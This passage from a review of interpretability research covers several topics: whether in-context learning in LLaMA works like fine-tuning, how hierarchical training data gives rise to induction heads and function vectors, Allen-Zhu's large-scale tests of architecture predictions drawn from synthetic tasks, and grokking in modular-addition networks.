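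They also point out that most entries of the constructed weight matrices are zero, while most of those in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, aren't. This is a weak argument, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match could fill in the zeros without changing the computation. Their argument about the order of the examples is better. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA's output depends on it. LLaMA's output was even more sensitive to order than the result of fine-tuning with order-sensitive variants of gradient descent. This rules out an exact equivalence, though not an approximate one.

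For their main test, Shen and colleagues used four text classification datasets and up to eight examples. They either put the examples in LLaMA's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them and left them out of the prompt. Some runs fine-tuned the whole model, and others only the value matrix of one layer, where the theory suggests that the learning might happen. They compared the results by three measures:

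- accuracy, where the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary has to be the right label
- token overlap, the share of the ten likeliest next tokens that two versions have in common
- overlap cosine similarity, which also compares the probabilities of the shared tokens and penalises missing ones

Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed LLaMA's most likely tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36% and 49%, depending on the dataset, and it took 512 examples to reach 65–75%. Shen and colleagues describe that accuracy as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

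LLaMA therefore doesn't use examples as though someone had fine-tuned it on them. The test provides less evidence about the narrower hypothesis that some layers fit a small internal model by gradient descent. Fine-tuning went through the examples 200 times, whereas the small transformers took one step per layer, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the places where an internal model might be. Low overlap is also weaker evidence against gradient descent than it seems, because versions of LLaMA fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates or for different lengths of time mostly had little overlap with each other.

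Even on regression problems, the algorithm may depend on the size of the model. Shen and colleagues cite work by Akyürek and colleagues in which only small transformers behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones were more like exact least squares. By contrast, von Oswald and colleagues say their deeper models use an improved form of gradient descent. For language models, Shen and colleagues suggest that the examples may help the model recognise a task it already knows. This explanation fits the evidence on function vector heads better than gradient descent does.

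### Data that produce several mechanisms at once

Regression problems are very unlike ordinary text. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) propose that the hierarchical structure of text produces three mechanisms seen in large models: induction heads, function vectors and self-repair after ablation (the Hydra effect).

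In the small experiment, each sequence has a hidden variable that influences another hidden variable in each of its segments. The last token of a segment depends on both, so a model can predict it better by combining clues from earlier segments. A flat version of the data has similar surface statistics but no variable for the whole sequence. Transformers trained on the hierarchical data scored much higher for all three phenomena than those trained on the flat data, which scored near zero. The difference in the Hydra effect was clear when the experimenters ablated single heads, but not when they ablated whole layers.

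Rohweder and colleagues then trained larger models on two kinds of artificial text. One came from a grammar that builds documents out of sections, sentences and phrases, with different common words in each document. The other was generated by drawing each token from fixed probabilities that depend on the last few tokens. After about 6,000 steps, the grammar model's induction scores rose sharply, in a curve similar to that of OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural text. The effect of its function vectors began to grow at about the same time, and its layers compensated for ablation (the Hydra effect) even more than OLMo-1B's did. The model trained on fixed probabilities developed neither induction heads nor the Hydra effect. The researchers didn't measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, so they couldn't compare those with a model trained on natural text.

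The conclusion that hierarchy is necessary goes further than the experiments support. In the flat data, earlier segments don't help predict later ones, so the model can't improve its predictions by looking back. Any data with useful information in the context might have worked. Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains, for example, produced induction heads without separate hidden variables for segments. The experiments do show that matching the surface statistics of text isn't enough.

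### Predictions tested at up to 8 billion parameters

Results on synthetic tasks can also predict which architectures will learn a skill more easily. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested predictions from models with fewer than 100 million parameters by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. These predictions are about architectures rather than circuits, so a correct prediction doesn't show that small and large models use the same algorithm.

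Several predictions are about Canon layers, which add to each position's vector a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it. This gives a model direct access to information about the preceding tokens, which it would otherwise need something like a previous-token head to get. Other predictions are about linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token.

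| Finding in small models on synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Up to 8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | no clear gain | gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, a simple linear model matches a more elaborate one | all differences within noise | confirmed |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving information from the prompt | gap visible but less convincing | gap persists |
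| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly than transformers | all models fail | no model reliably beats guessing |

At 8 billion parameters, a transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary transformer's final score on a broad knowledge test with about 30% fewer training tokens. An earlier study that trained models on 100 billion tokens had found no clear benefit. Allen-Zhu can't say whether the longer training or the better text made the difference visible. The Canon version also encoded positions differently, so the gain can't be attributed to the Canon layers alone.

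Linear models matched or beat transformers when scores were averaged over 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, so these benchmarks did not reveal the linear models' weakness in retrieval. Allen-Zhu then gave each model five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for the first person's. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time and linear models 72–98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97%.

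The multi-step prediction remains untested on web text. A typical question gives Ann's birth year, says that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and asks for Bob's, with three possible years to choose from. The model has to answer at once, without writing out the intermediate step. Only the largest transformers did noticeably better than guessing, scoring about 50% against 33.3%, and most of that advantage disappeared when other text surrounded the statements. If all models fail, their scores can't show which architecture learns the skill faster. Allen-Zhu argues that synthetic tasks are better for this comparison, because small models can learn the skill from them well enough to show differences between architectures.

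### When a mechanism carries over

A mechanism seems most likely to reappear if it helps the model predict its training data. Ordinary text contains many sums and repeated phrases, but few sets of exact regression problems. This may be why the evidence for circles and induction heads in language models is much stronger than the evidence for gradient descent. It also suggests that training on multi-step questions could help models answer them, and Allen-Zhu recommends mixing such examples into the training text early on.

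A network may also learn an easier solution before the mechanism, or instead of it. Zhong and colleagues' networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm rather than the clock when their attention was weak. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the main alternative was memorisation. The network memorised its training sums within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on new sums jumped only after more than 9,000. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

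The circuit had been forming throughout the delay. Nanda and colleagues showed this by deleting the five key frequencies from the logits and measuring the loss on the training sums. That loss rose long before accuracy on new sums did, so the model was already relying on the circles. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, then removed the memorised answers, because the circuit could produce the same answers with smaller weights. The model never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint, and it generalised without a delay when it had enough training data.

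Pretraining on web text uses a far larger dataset and a different weight decay setting, and the model usually sees each text only a few times. Barez and colleagues report that no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. The order of events does recur in masked language models such as BERT, where attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement.
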